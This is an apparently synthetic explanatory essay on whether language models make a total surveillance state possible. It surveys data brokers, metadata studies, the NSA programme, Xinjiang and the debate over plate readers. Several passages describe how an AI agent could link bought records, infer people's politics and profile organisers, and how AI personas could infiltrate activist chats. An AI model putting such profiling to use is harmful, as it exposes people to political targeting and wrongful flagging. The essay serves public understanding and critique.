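# AI-enabled mass surveillance and the risk of a total surveillance state

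## Surveillance records, data brokers and language models

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or a large part of a population without suspicion of any particular person. Governments have carried it out with informers, opened mail and tapped telephones, and more recently with the records that phones, bank cards and websites produce in ordinary use. A state can order companies to hand over many of these records, and it can buy many others. Until recently, people had to do most of the reading, and there was always far more than they could read. Large language models, AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and can read, summarise, infer and write, may remove that limit. Some lawyers, researchers and AI executives fear that the result could be a total surveillance state, one that can observe and interpret most of what nearly everyone does and uses this to control them. Others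 think that existing law is already an obstacle, or that the models make too many mistakes to be used this way.

### Mass and targeted surveillance

Targeted surveillance is the monitoring of named people or groups chosen for a stated reason. In *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Emmerson (2014) explained that when officials already suspect somebody, a judge or minister can weigh the intrusion against its likely value to that investigation before the surveillance starts. When officials want access to everybody's communications, there is no particular case to weigh, so the argument has to be about the whole system.

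Wiretaps are among the most targeted forms of surveillance in the United States. Investigators must persuade a judge to authorise each one, and the order lapses after 30 days unless the judge extends it. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that year, about half of them mainly to investigate drug offences. The average wiretap ran for 47 days and cost $92,963.

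The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, ran a programme that collected people's telephone records before it had any reason to suspect them. David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described the programme to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). Under a court order, certain telephone companies handed over nearly all their customers' call records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could begin a search only from a "seed" number, after one of 22 designated officials had found reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then follow the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. The government later cut the three steps to two. Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal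 surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) estimates that roughly 25,000 people are within two steps of a single seed. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress eventually closed it.

David Anderson, then the United Kingdom's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, argued in 2016 that storing data in bulk is not mass surveillance if safeguards stop officials from searching it indiscriminately. (The passage appears in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, or FRA.) Medine's board held that routinely collecting a nation's calling records is harmful in itself, because it shifts the balance of power between state and citizen and gives people reason to avoid lawful contact with, for example, a journalist or a campaign group. If mass surveillance means collecting data on large numbers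 of people without suspicion, the phone programme qualified, since the NSA held records on millions of people it suspected of nothing. But Anderson had a point about safeguards, because the rules on searching the records were most Americans' only protection.

Xinjiang, in western China, is probably the closest real case to a total surveillance state, far closer than the wiretap or the phone programme. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officials there to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that pools data on everyone in the region. The platform tracks phones, vehicles and identity cards, and records electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It alerts officials when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, or when it loses track of a phone. Police collect data on 36 types of people in particular, including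 those who have stopped using smartphones and those who fail to "socialize with neighbors". Checkpoints then limit where a person can go. One man recently released from detention set off an alarm when he walked into a shopping mall. The police told him to avoid public places, and when he asked whether he should just stay at home, the officer said that would be better.

This evidence comes from the app's design and from interviews, so it shows more clearly what the authorities wanted to catch than how much they caught. The triggers were crude. Conventional software can detect a mismatch between a driver and a registration document, and the platform sent officials out to decide what the mismatch meant.

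### One person's records

Denise Marsh is an invented bookkeeper in Fresno, California. On an ordinary Thursday, a weather app on her phone logs her position as she leaves home, and a roadside camera photographs her number plate on her way to work. At lunch she pays by card at a pharmacy, and in the afternoon she searches the web for the side effects of what she bought. She phones a clinic and exchanges a few messages with her sister. The weather app also logs the two hours she spends that evening at a church hall where a tenants' group meets.

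| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | Whether anyone sells it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Coordinates and times | App makers, advertising firms, the phone company | Yes, where apps gathered it |
| Card payment | Shop, amount, time | Bank, card network, shop | In part, as lists of people sorted by what they buy |
| Search query | The words she typed, and when | Search company | Seldom the query log itself, but browsing histories are on the market |
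| Call and message metadata | Who contacted whom, and when | Phone company, messaging service | Seldom directly, though firms sell data on people's relationships |
| Number-plate photograph | Plate, place, time | Police or a private camera operator | Private operators sell access |

Federal law forbids the phone company to share its records with the government except in listed circumstances, as Medine pointed out. The weather app's records do not have the same protection. No single holder knows very much. The pharmacy has a record of a purchase and the camera operator has a record of a car at a junction, but neither knows that Denise goes to tenants' meetings.

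### Metadata and content

Most of what Denise left behind is metadata, which is data about a communication or event, such as who, when and where. For a phone call, this is roughly what an itemised bill shows: the two numbers, the date and time, and the duration. Content is the substance of the communication, in this case the words she and the clinic spoke. Her search query is closer to content, which may be why people tend to feel more protective of their searches. American officials used this distinction to defend the NSA programme, and President Obama stressed that the agency was "not looking at content".

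The defence is weaker than it sounds, because many telephone numbers serve a single purpose. If someone rings a cancer ward every third week, an observer can guess why without a transcript. Metadata is also far easier to analyse than recorded speech, because every call record has the same few fields and a computer can sort and count millions of them.

*MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014) tested this on 546 volunteers, who let an app send in their phone logs, typically for a few months. The researchers checked the 33,688 numbers in those logs against public directories and could identify only 18 per cent. These still showed that 57 per cent of the volunteers had been in contact with a health service, 8 per cent with a religious organisation and 4 per cent with a politician's office or campaign. Sequences of calls revealed more. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, had calls with a laboratory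 and a pharmacy, and rang the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats; public sources confirmed the heart condition. The researchers did not state the obvious inference about another volunteer, who had a long early-morning call with her sister, rang the local branch of Planned Parenthood (a reproductive-health provider) several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks.

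Such guesses can be wrong. Someone who calls a campaign office may be a supporter, a caterer or a person with a complaint. The researchers could check their guesses about religion because some volunteers stated theirs on Facebook. They assumed that people belonged to whichever faith they phoned most, and were right about 11 of 15. That is impressive for so simple a rule, but it would be a poor basis for acting against anyone. The researchers also described five call patterns in detail, of which they confirmed two, and chose not to contact the other three people. The later published version of the study was larger, with more than 800 volunteers and, according to Stanford University, about six months of records. It also found that records of calls and texts alone could point to illness and gun ownership.

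Location data works in a similar way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Korean authorities published the movements of infected people. *Too Much Information*, an analysis of those notices, found that 11.4 per cent revealed the patient's religion and 7.1 per cent a hobby, usually through regular visits to the same place. Outbreaks at prayer meetings raised the first figure, but notices intended to give health information still revealed religious information as well.

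### What a data broker does

A data broker is a company that collects personal records from many sources and sells them. The people in the records have usually never dealt with it. California makes brokers register, and CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, put the number at 581 in June 2026, the most since the registry opened in 2020. Some are household names. General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis all appear, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026), which listed the Trump administration and AI companies among the buyers. (Registration shows that a company sells some personal data. It does not show that T-Mobile, for instance, sells call records.)

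A data broker buys or gathers records from apps, shops, public files and other brokers. It then matches entries that seem to belong to the same person, using shared details such as an email address or the advertising identifier that a phone gives to apps. This is called record linkage. The broker then adds guesses about income, religion or politics, and sells the result as a profile or as a list of people with some trait. Datamasters, a broker that California pursued for failing to register, resold information on millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, and offered lists sorted by political views, grocery purchases and banking activity, according to Baird Holm's *California Brings New Enforcement Actions Against Data Brokers*. As early as 2014, Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that brokers often know as much about people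 as their family and friends do, or more, according to Nextgov's *FTC Lifts the Veil on Companies That Sell Your Data* (2014).

The registry probably understates the data broker trade. *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Michael Macko, the California regulator's deputy head of enforcement, doubted in May 2026 that every broker had registered. Some brokers that did register say they filled in the forms incorrectly. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to delete a Californian's data on request. By June, about 300,000 people had asked, less than 1% of the state's residents.

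Most of data brokers' customers are advertisers, but others can buy the data too, and US government agencies do. The government calls personal data that anyone can buy "commercially available information."

### What language models add

Software for combining such records is older than language models. Police and intelligence agencies have long used platforms such as Gotham, from the American company Palantir, to bring together location, financial and communications data and build what analysts call a pattern of life, a picture of a person's routines, places and contacts. In 2014, Emmerson described programs that linked names, numbers and internet addresses and looked for places where people's movements crossed. Anyone with the right databases could have connected Denise's phone to her car ten years ago without a language model.

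Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes two limits of older tools: they linked datasets mainly through shared identifiers, such as a name or telephone number, and they needed analysts to sort the material into categories first. They were therefore suited to a table of card payments, but not to unstructured text such as the minutes of a tenants' meeting, a long complaint to a landlord or three years of posts on a neighbourhood forum. A keyword search for "rent strike" will find that phrase but miss the member who wrote that everyone should just stop paying in March. A language model can process such text without prior sorting, extract facts and infer things the writer never stated. In some tests, models have worked out who wrote an unsigned passage.

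With a conventional database, an analyst has to know which fields to search, for example, to find every phone within fifty metres of a hall between seven and nine on a Thursday. With a language model, the analyst can also ask for a judgement that isn't stored in any field. Just Security gives the example "Who is likely to take part in an ICE protest?", where ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency.

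An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. An official who wanted to know who organises tenants in Fresno could set an agent to read the forum, collect the names, look for phones that were regularly at the hall on Thursdays, match those phones to home addresses and write a paragraph on each person. The paragraph on Denise might be wrong about her politics, since she may go to the church hall for choir practice in the next room, but it would read as fluently as an accurate one.

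### Collecting records and making sense of them

For most of the history of surveillance, making sense of records has cost more than collecting them. At $92,963 per wiretap, tapping every adult in the United States would cost about $25 trillion, which is most of a year's national output. This is only a rough guide to the cost of analyzing purchased records, because a wiretap captures live conversation and most purchased records contain none. But it helps explain why a government could store a whole country's calls and still know little about nearly everyone who made them.

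During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quoted a warning from Dario Amodei, the AI company's chief executive, that powerful AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The government can already buy the records he describes. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the department already has enough policy to avoid a regulatory vacuum, and attributed the dispute to personalities and politics.

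Part of the disagreement is over what counts as surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, but according to Just Security, the government does not count its purchases of commercial data as surveillance. By that definition, using a language model to read purchased records on millions of people would not be mass surveillance either, however much it revealed. The NSA's analysts at least had to justify a seed number before searching the phone records. For purchased data, a 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies suggests controls such as written justification and restricted access, but lets each agency decide which it needs.

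## The argument that AI makes a total surveillance state possible

Purchased records of this kind are where the argument for the danger starts. The people who make it include a security technologist, the head of an AI company, a civil-liberties lawyer and a journalist who reported on the Snowden files. None of them lays out the whole of it in order, and they differ over parts of it. Assembled from their writings, the strongest version has six steps:

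1. Records exist on nearly everyone.
2. States can get these records without suspecting anyone in particular.
3. What limited their use was the human labour of linking and reading them.
4. Language models remove that limit, at a cost and an error rate that a state can bear.
5. Some governments will use the new capacity for control, and institutions will not reliably stop them.
6. Such control would be hard to undo.

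Steps 1 to 4 concern what a state could find out if it tried, while steps 5 and 6 concern politics. Someone can accept the first four and still expect courts, elections or lack of interest to prevent a total surveillance state. If "possible" means only that a state would have the means, the first four steps are enough. Showing that such a state is likely also requires step 5. Step 6 bears on how bad it would be, since people can recover from a government that spies on them for ten years and then falls.

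The argument depends on six steps, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 53 per cent chance.

### Records without suspicion

The first two steps are the easiest to defend, at least for the United States. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. His warning about scattered, innocuous data comes from the same statement. *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described the procedure as "just a procurement contract".

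Dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). Their brief, which *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes, cites about 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States as of 2018 and notes that social media platforms log what people read and the posts they later delete.

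Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *The age of spying* that states would also have a reason to collect more data if AI made it easy to analyze what they collect. He takes his example from *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei, who thinks the US government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. Until now there was little point in doing so because nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but an AI system could transcribe them and infer the loyalties of most citizens.

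Amodei and Irion disagree over whose records matter. Amodei objects to mass surveillance of Americans but supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Irion replies in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that a limit on domestic surveillance leaves the rest of the world as a legitimate target. The safeguard Anthropic fought for would therefore not weaken step 2 for someone in Amsterdam or Nairobi.

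### Surveillance and spying

Step 3 draws heavily on a distinction between surveillance and spying that Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, made in 2023 in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. In his example, a private detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom he met and what he bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what the target said. Phones and bank cards automated surveillance and made it so cheap that companies now do it to everyone. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them, even when a government had hacked into the phone. China's censors instead blocked particular words and phrases, which was crude and easy to evade.

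In ordinary usage both jobs are surveillance, and the line between them looks much like the one between metadata and content. Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher whom Yank-Jacobs quotes, draws the line a little differently, saying that surveillance tracks what people do, while spying works out what they intend. Her version fits the evidence better. The phone logs in the MetaPhone study contained no speech and could be collected automatically, but they pointed to a heart condition only after a researcher had thought about what the calls meant.

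One recalled estimate gives a rough sense of how much the shortage of people held governments back. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, said in an interview excerpted by New Savanna (2026) that one intelligence agency had estimated that processing a year's data properly would take eight million analysts, the equivalent of about one in twenty American workers. Ball was speaking from memory and could not say which agency it was, so the figure is only illustrative.

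James Ball, who covered the Snowden revelations for the Guardian, writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA's director wanted to "collect it all" but that the agency could not analyse so much in real time. The agency spent billions of dollars and could point to one success, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. This is good evidence that the programme achieved little, but weaker evidence that a shortage of analysts was the reason. The call records of millions of people may include very few from terrorists, in which case faster analysis would not have helped much. The NSA's analysts also needed a specific phone number to start from and an official's approval before they could search, so some of the limits on the programme were legal.

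### What a language model would let a state ask

Schneier's case for step 4 is mostly a list of questions. Stored location records already let an investigator search past movements without a suspect in mind. For instance, the investigator can look for pairs of phones that approached each other, were switched off for an hour and then moved apart, which suggests a secret meeting. Language models would allow the same kind of search through conversations. An official could ask who has been discussing a subject and how the discussion has changed. The official could also map an organisation by looking for someone whose instructions other people keep passing on, or find a person's confidants by looking at who hears their secrets. Schneier's *AI and Spying* repeated the argument in 2025 with footnotes and few changes.

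Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, worries about analysts using AI to find people by their beliefs. In Just Security, she imagines an analyst asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. The analyst doesn't have to define "unAmerican", because the model will apply its own definition.

Patel's second article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* in Just Security, explains how such questions avoid existing rules. American agencies that intercept foreigners' communications also collect those of many Americans. Under one of the main programmes, restrictions apply when an analyst searches for a particular American by typing a name or an email address, and the system logs each such search. An AI model can search by meaning, so it can find the organiser of a protest without anyone typing a name, even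 if the organiser never wrote the word "protest". If Denise Marsh's messages were in the database, a question about tenant organisers could identify her without anyone having searched for her by name.

The strongest version of the argument is in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which suggests that an AI system could list everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, including people who have never said so. Amodei attributes this ability to "sufficiently powerful AI", meaning AI more advanced than the models of January 2026. The OpenAI and Google scientists wrote in March that the AI layer joining all the data streams together "does not yet exist". By August, James Ball was writing that existing language models were more than capable of the job. These accounts differ partly because the scientists had in mind a single system that follows a whole population in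 real time, while Ball was thinking of parts that agencies could already put together.

Schneier admits that AI tools miss important things and get others wrong, but adds that "so do humans", who, unlike the tools, cannot be copied by the million. Patel thinks these errors add to the danger, because a person wrongly flagged may end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. She cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were right by 20 to 60 per cent, and she notes that analysts tend to defer to a machine. An analyst may also expect more blame for ignoring a real warning than for acting on a false one.

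Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on who is harmed by the mistakes. A prosecutor has to prove a case in court and needs the model to be right. A government that mainly wants to keep people away from protests can tolerate many mistakes, because other people suffer for them. But if the system flags people more or less at random, obeying the government no longer protects anyone, and fear stops keeping people obedient.

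### From knowledge to control

James Ball's scenario illustrates how a government might use this capacity for control. Immigration agents arrive in an American city, and residents start to organise against them, as people in other cities have done. Federal agencies compare posts about the protests with datasets they have bought. Anyone who once used an anonymous X account to log in to a delivery service has linked that account to a real name and perhaps a home address. The FBI has also spent months running hundreds of AI personas, supposedly to watch for foreign interference, which have won enough trust to join the Signal and Telegram groups where organisers plan. By the time anyone reaches the street, the government has read the messages and loaded the organisers' faces into recognition systems, which alert police when an organiser crosses a police line. Mass arrests follow, on charges such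 as conspiracy.

Police have long infiltrated protest groups. In Ball's scenario, AI lets them do it hundreds of times over and read everything the infiltrators bring back. But the arrests that follow still require jail cells and the cooperation of officers, prosecutors and judges. Ball writes only that an administration "could at least argue" that existing law allows all of this.

Amodei considers the need for human cooperation the main check on repression. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, he argues, and people will refuse some of them. AI systems would have no such limits, and because they need so few operators, a small group in a democracy could use them to get around the usual safeguards. His argument covers armed drones as well as surveillance, and it is stronger for the two together, because police could still refuse to make arrests in a state that had automated only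 its analysts.

Automatic enforcement would get around some of that refusal. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Jon Penney describe systems that detect someone littering or jaywalking, enter it on the person's official record and immediately issue a fine. They mention Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at an intersection, and a large screen nearby showed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

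Schneier and Penney's deeper worry is that social progress becomes impossible when surveillance deters people from experimenting, in public or in private, with behavior that is illegal or considered immoral. Americans once regarded same-sex relationships and marijuana as immoral and illegal, then as moral but illegal, and finally as moral and legal. In the long middle period, some people had to break the law before others could see that doing so did no harm.

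"Impossible" is too strong, because laws also change through court cases, arguments and the example of other countries. Perfect enforcement could even speed up the repeal of some bad laws, because a majority that gets a fine for every jaywalk will soon want the rule changed. But this would help minorities less. Even strict enforcement of a law against same-sex relationships would never have affected most people directly, and this is the kind of case Schneier and Penney have in mind.

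Nobody in this group treats step 5 as inevitable. Schneier came closest in 2023, writing that "we haven't done anything to limit mass surveillance" and asking why spying would be any different. That was an exaggeration, since Congress had closed the NSA's phone-records programme. By July 2026 he and Penney were calling for bans on facial recognition and limits on how long companies keep data, and insisting that "we can still choose a different path". Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants Congress to stop the government from buying bulk data, which would be pointless if he thought the law could not restrain surveillance. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), trusts safeguards and monitoring more than the wording of contracts. He wants companies to track mass analysis of personal data as they track the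 risk of bioweapons.

Patel and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are more pessimistic about the present administration. Patel thinks the danger of misuse is "not hypothetical", and EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* argues that the government already wants to use AI to spy on Americans en masse through purchased data.

Step 6 comes mainly from Amodei, who argues that a population without powerful AI of its own could hardly overthrow a government that had it. Schneier and Penney reach a similar conclusion through a slower process, in which a society loses the ability to revise its own rules. Patel's case does not depend on this step, because even a few years of political profiling would do enough harm.

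### What would count against each step

| Step | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Records on nearly everyone | Audits that find large parts of the population missing from the files, or attached to the wrong records |
| 2. Access without suspicion | A ban on buying records without a warrant, and proof that agencies obey it |
| 3. Labour was the limit | States that had plenty of readers and still made little use of their records, or that held back for legal reasons |
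| 4. Models remove the limit | Large trials in which checking the model's mistakes takes almost as many people as reading the records did |
| 5. Use for control | Governments with the capacity and a motive that leave it unused for years, or that courts, legislatures or their own staff stop |
| 6. Hard to undo | A surveillance state of this kind that falls, or that its successors dismantle |

Anyone with access to the files and the purchase contracts could check the first two steps. Step 4 is only partly testable. A researcher who knows the right answer can check whether a model has linked two accounts correctly, but predictions about people are harder to check. Patel points out that if a model flags someone as a threat and that person never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented an attack.

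The evidence so far on step 5 is hard to interpret. James Ball calls mass surveillance "the dog that never barked", since London is full of cameras and life there goes on much as before. He thinks this is because nobody watches the footage. If he is right, London's experience is weak evidence of how governments will behave once a machine can watch all of it.

Schneier and Penney believe that what is coming has "no real historical precursors", and that even East Germany's informers and the FBI's index cards look archaic beside it. If they are right, past cases would not be good counterexamples to steps 5 and 6. But the Stasi and the FBI's files on supposed communists, two of the most familiar warnings about surveillance, would not be much use as evidence for those steps either.

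## The arguments that the danger is overstated

Most sceptics dispute only one or two steps of the six-step argument, and several were replying to something else, such as a warning about human extinction or a campaign to take down number-plate cameras. The sceptics include technology-policy think tanks, a federal judge, two criminologists who used to be police officers, and political scientists who study dictatorships.

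### Whether AI adds much to existing tools

If agencies can already track whomever they like, steps 3 and 4 overstate the importance of language models. David Moschella made this argument briefly in *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. He wrote that China has shown that "widespread societal surveillance can occur with or without advanced AI", and that other countries can choose whether to follow it. Evidence from Xinjiang partly supports him, since the police platform there relied on triggers that ordinary software could check.

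In March 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI's director, confirmed that the bureau was again buying Americans' location data from brokers. The website Silicon Canals concluded that the FBI needs no breakthrough in AI, only "a spreadsheet and a subpoena". Nick Robins-Early made a similar case in the Guardian that month, in *How the FBI can conduct mass surveillance* (2026). Neither meant to reassure readers, and Silicon Canals warned that Congress might regulate algorithms but leave the trade in personal data as it is. Their argument is a reason to worry less about AI, but not to worry less about surveillance.

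In *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, Castro (2023) also questioned the motives of the people raising the alarm. He was answering Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who had called AI a surveillance technology. Castro replied that this was like calling binoculars a surveillance technology, when sports fans use them too. He suspects that privacy campaigners lost the arguments over facial recognition and predictive policing and are now repeating them as arguments about AI. He may be right about some campaigners, but the six-step argument requires only that a government can use AI for surveillance, even if that isn't AI's main purpose.

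The political scientist Minxin Pei has much better evidence, drawn from the yearbooks that China's county governments publish. He told China Leadership Monitor (2024) that the backbone of the country's surveillance system is "labor and organization" rather than facial recognition or big data. He estimates that ordinary informants, most of them unpaid, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people. Around politically sensitive dates, local officials may assign five people to watch a single target. The technology has many blind spots, because people can wear masks or leave their phones at home, so somebody still has to check in person where the target is.

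If much of the work is knocking on doors, a machine that reads faster will not save much labour. This is a problem for step 3, which rests on the claim that reading and linking were the labour that mattered. But Pei says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of China's system works, because most reporting relies on records of what equipment the authorities bought. The system he describes also predates capable AI agents.

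*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) quotes two people who make the usual reply. Oliver Stephenson, of the Federation of American Scientists, says that surveillance used to be limited by the collection of data and is now limited by its analysis. David Bader, a data scientist, says that AI has made it trivial to profile millions of Americans from billions of records, which used to be impractical. Bader overstates the change, since data brokers were sorting millions of people into lists long before language models, but those lists were much cruder than an account of somebody's life.

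How much AI adds depends on how many people a government wants to know about. Suppose an analyst with bought records and ordinary software needs four hours to work out one person's routines, contacts and opinions. Two analysts could then cover a thousand activists in a year, but covering every adult in the United States would take about half a million, more than ten times the FBI's staff. The sceptics are therefore largely right about targeted surveillance, for which existing tools are often enough, but they are wrong about mass surveillance if language models can do this work cheaply and accurately enough.

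### Predictions that did not come true

Warnings about surveillance have a poor record in democracies, which is a problem for step 5. Even Ball, who thinks the danger is real, concedes that after some initial outrage at Snowden's disclosures "the world largely shrugged". *Don't Fear -- nor deny -- Flock Cameras, a valuable police asset* (Lowry, 2026) lists the surveillance Americans now live with, including apps that track them all day and security cameras at about 60 million homes. Lowry writes that the only reliable way to stay off camera is to stay inside and draw the curtains. None of this has produced a total surveillance state, and a sceptic can fairly doubt that one is coming.

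Some writers see these fears as another panic about technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, and applies the word to AI. City Journal's *Stop Freaking Out About Flock* (2026) calls the backlash against number-plate readers "a classic moral panic". A history of false alarms is a good reason to be less confident in the next alarm. But under the 2024 paper's definition, a technopanic can be a response to a technology that really is dangerous.

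Ball replies, as he does about London's cameras, that nobody could watch everything. He quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks liberal rights survive for now thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". If Ball is right, the good record will end once machines do the watching. A sceptic can instead argue that courts, elections and the press restrained governments that could have done more, in which case the record will last as long as those institutions do.

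Police databases allow a rough test, because looking somebody up in one has been easy for years. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, the two former police officers, describe the results in City Journal. In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor reported that over half of the 11,000 people with access to the state's police databases had made searches that suggested misuse. About 100 officers had looked up one former colleague's driving-licence record, more than 400 times in all. More recently, a police chief in Georgia searched for an ex-girlfriend's number plate roughly 600 times. Many officials looked people up when it was easy to do so, which fits Ball's explanation. But an officer spying on an ex is very different from a government suppressing its opponents, so these cases support only a weak form of step 5.

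Lowry thinks such abuse is rare. The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom the authorities had charged with misusing plate readers or accused of it, and he compares that number with 120,000 cameras and 20 billion scans a month. But the relevant figures are how many officers can search the database and how often anyone checks their searches, not the number of cameras. When California's state auditor examined four agencies in 2020, none had ever audited a search. In one Missouri city, officers explained 85 per cent of their searches with one word.

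Life in London could also look unchanged even if some people had become more careful about whom they met or what they searched for.

### Solved crimes and fewer human readers

Other sceptics accept that governments can see more than before and think the public benefits from it. They doubt the assumption in step 5 that governments will want to use this capacity for control, since police have plenty of ordinary crime to solve.

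Lehman's *In Defense of Flock* argues for number-plate readers on the grounds that they help police solve crimes and so deter people from committing them. These cameras photograph each passing plate and add it to a searchable database. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, has them in more than 6,000 American communities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that the likelihood of arrest deters crime, but doubts that Lehman would welcome a police camera pointed at his own front door.

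According to Lowry, the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, credits the cameras with helping to solve 15 murders, 17 kidnappings and 172 missing-persons cases since 2024. These counts don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway, as Lowry partly concedes.

Mourtgos and Adams compared monthly crime figures from 216 agencies that switched on their first fixed plate readers at different times with those from about 1,800 other agencies. In the year after the cameras arrived, vehicle theft fell by about 11 per cent relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that the cameras caused the decline, rather than a general drop in crime. The share of thefts that police cleared with an arrest rose by about 16 per cent, but the rise began before the cameras went live, and departments often buy them as part of a wider push against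 car theft. Police did not recover a larger share of stolen vehicles. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) states that the company supplied the installation data but did not fund the research.

The 16 per cent is a relative increase. American police cleared 8.2 per cent of vehicle thefts in 2023, and a 16 per cent increase would raise that to only about 9.5 per cent.

Earlier research on licence plate readers is less favourable. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) studied Atlantic City, an island city that put readers on every road in and out. It found fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes, but no fall in violent crime overall. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that the city started another crime programme in the same month, and finds similar problems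 in most of the other studies.

| Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of patrol cars with readers in auto-theft hot spots | No detectable effect on theft | More than ten years old; tested mobile readers |
| Randomised trial of patrol cars in Arizona | More arrests and recovered vehicles, but no fall in theft | More than ten years old; tested mobile readers |
| Roadblocks with readers in Buffalo, 2017 | Violent crime fell in a simple comparison but rose after adjustment for the seasons | The result depends on the method |
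| Fixed cameras in Charlotte, 2019 | Police solved more vehicle thefts and robberies, but the gain could be chance once differences between cases were taken into account | Other police technology was running at the same time |
| Atlantic City, 2025 | Fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes | Another programme began in the same month |
| 216 agencies, 2026 | Vehicle theft down about 11 per cent | Arrests were already rising |

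Ordinary street cameras have a longer record. Security World Market, a trade publication, reports a synthesis that found they reduced crime by 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban subway stations. Another review found that they tended to reduce property, vehicle and drug crime, but not violent crime or disorder. It also stressed that somebody should actively monitor the cameras. If monitoring matters, AI that watched every feed would probably make the cameras more useful, but it would also remove the limit that Ball thinks has protected Londoners.

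These benefits come from a fairly narrow use of the data. A plate reader can catch a stolen car by comparing each passing plate with a list of stolen ones, without storing the rest. Reason Foundation favours a model law that requires a warrant to see where a car was more than 24 hours earlier, with an exception for stolen vehicles and emergencies. It also describes harm that rules against misuse would not prevent. In Colorado, an officer issued Chrisanna Elser a summons for stealing a package because a camera had recorded a truck like hers in town at about the right time, and he declined to look at her own footage. She spent two weeks clearing her name. None of these studies tested what the public would gain from a language model that read everyone's records, so they are weak support for allowing one.

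Evidence about prevented attacks is harder to judge. The NSA's phone-records programme achieved little, but Section 702, a law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, has a better reputation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) cites the federal oversight board's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown searching this data for information about Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and the group notes that "the sky has not yet fallen". That proves very little, because existing court certifications let the surveillance continue until March 2027.

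Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that automation could even protect privacy. He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted in Just Security). He added that a computer is not a sentient being and that, because it sifts the data first, it "keeps most private data from being read by any intelligence officer" (quoted in Daily Kos, 2005). An essay in City Journal similarly objected to equating computer interception with surveillance.

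Posner has a point, because if an agency holds a million messages and wants the three about a bomb, most people would rather have a machine look through them first than a person. In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel explored ways to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. A simple example would be an airport scanner that detects explosives without showing anyone the contents of the bag.

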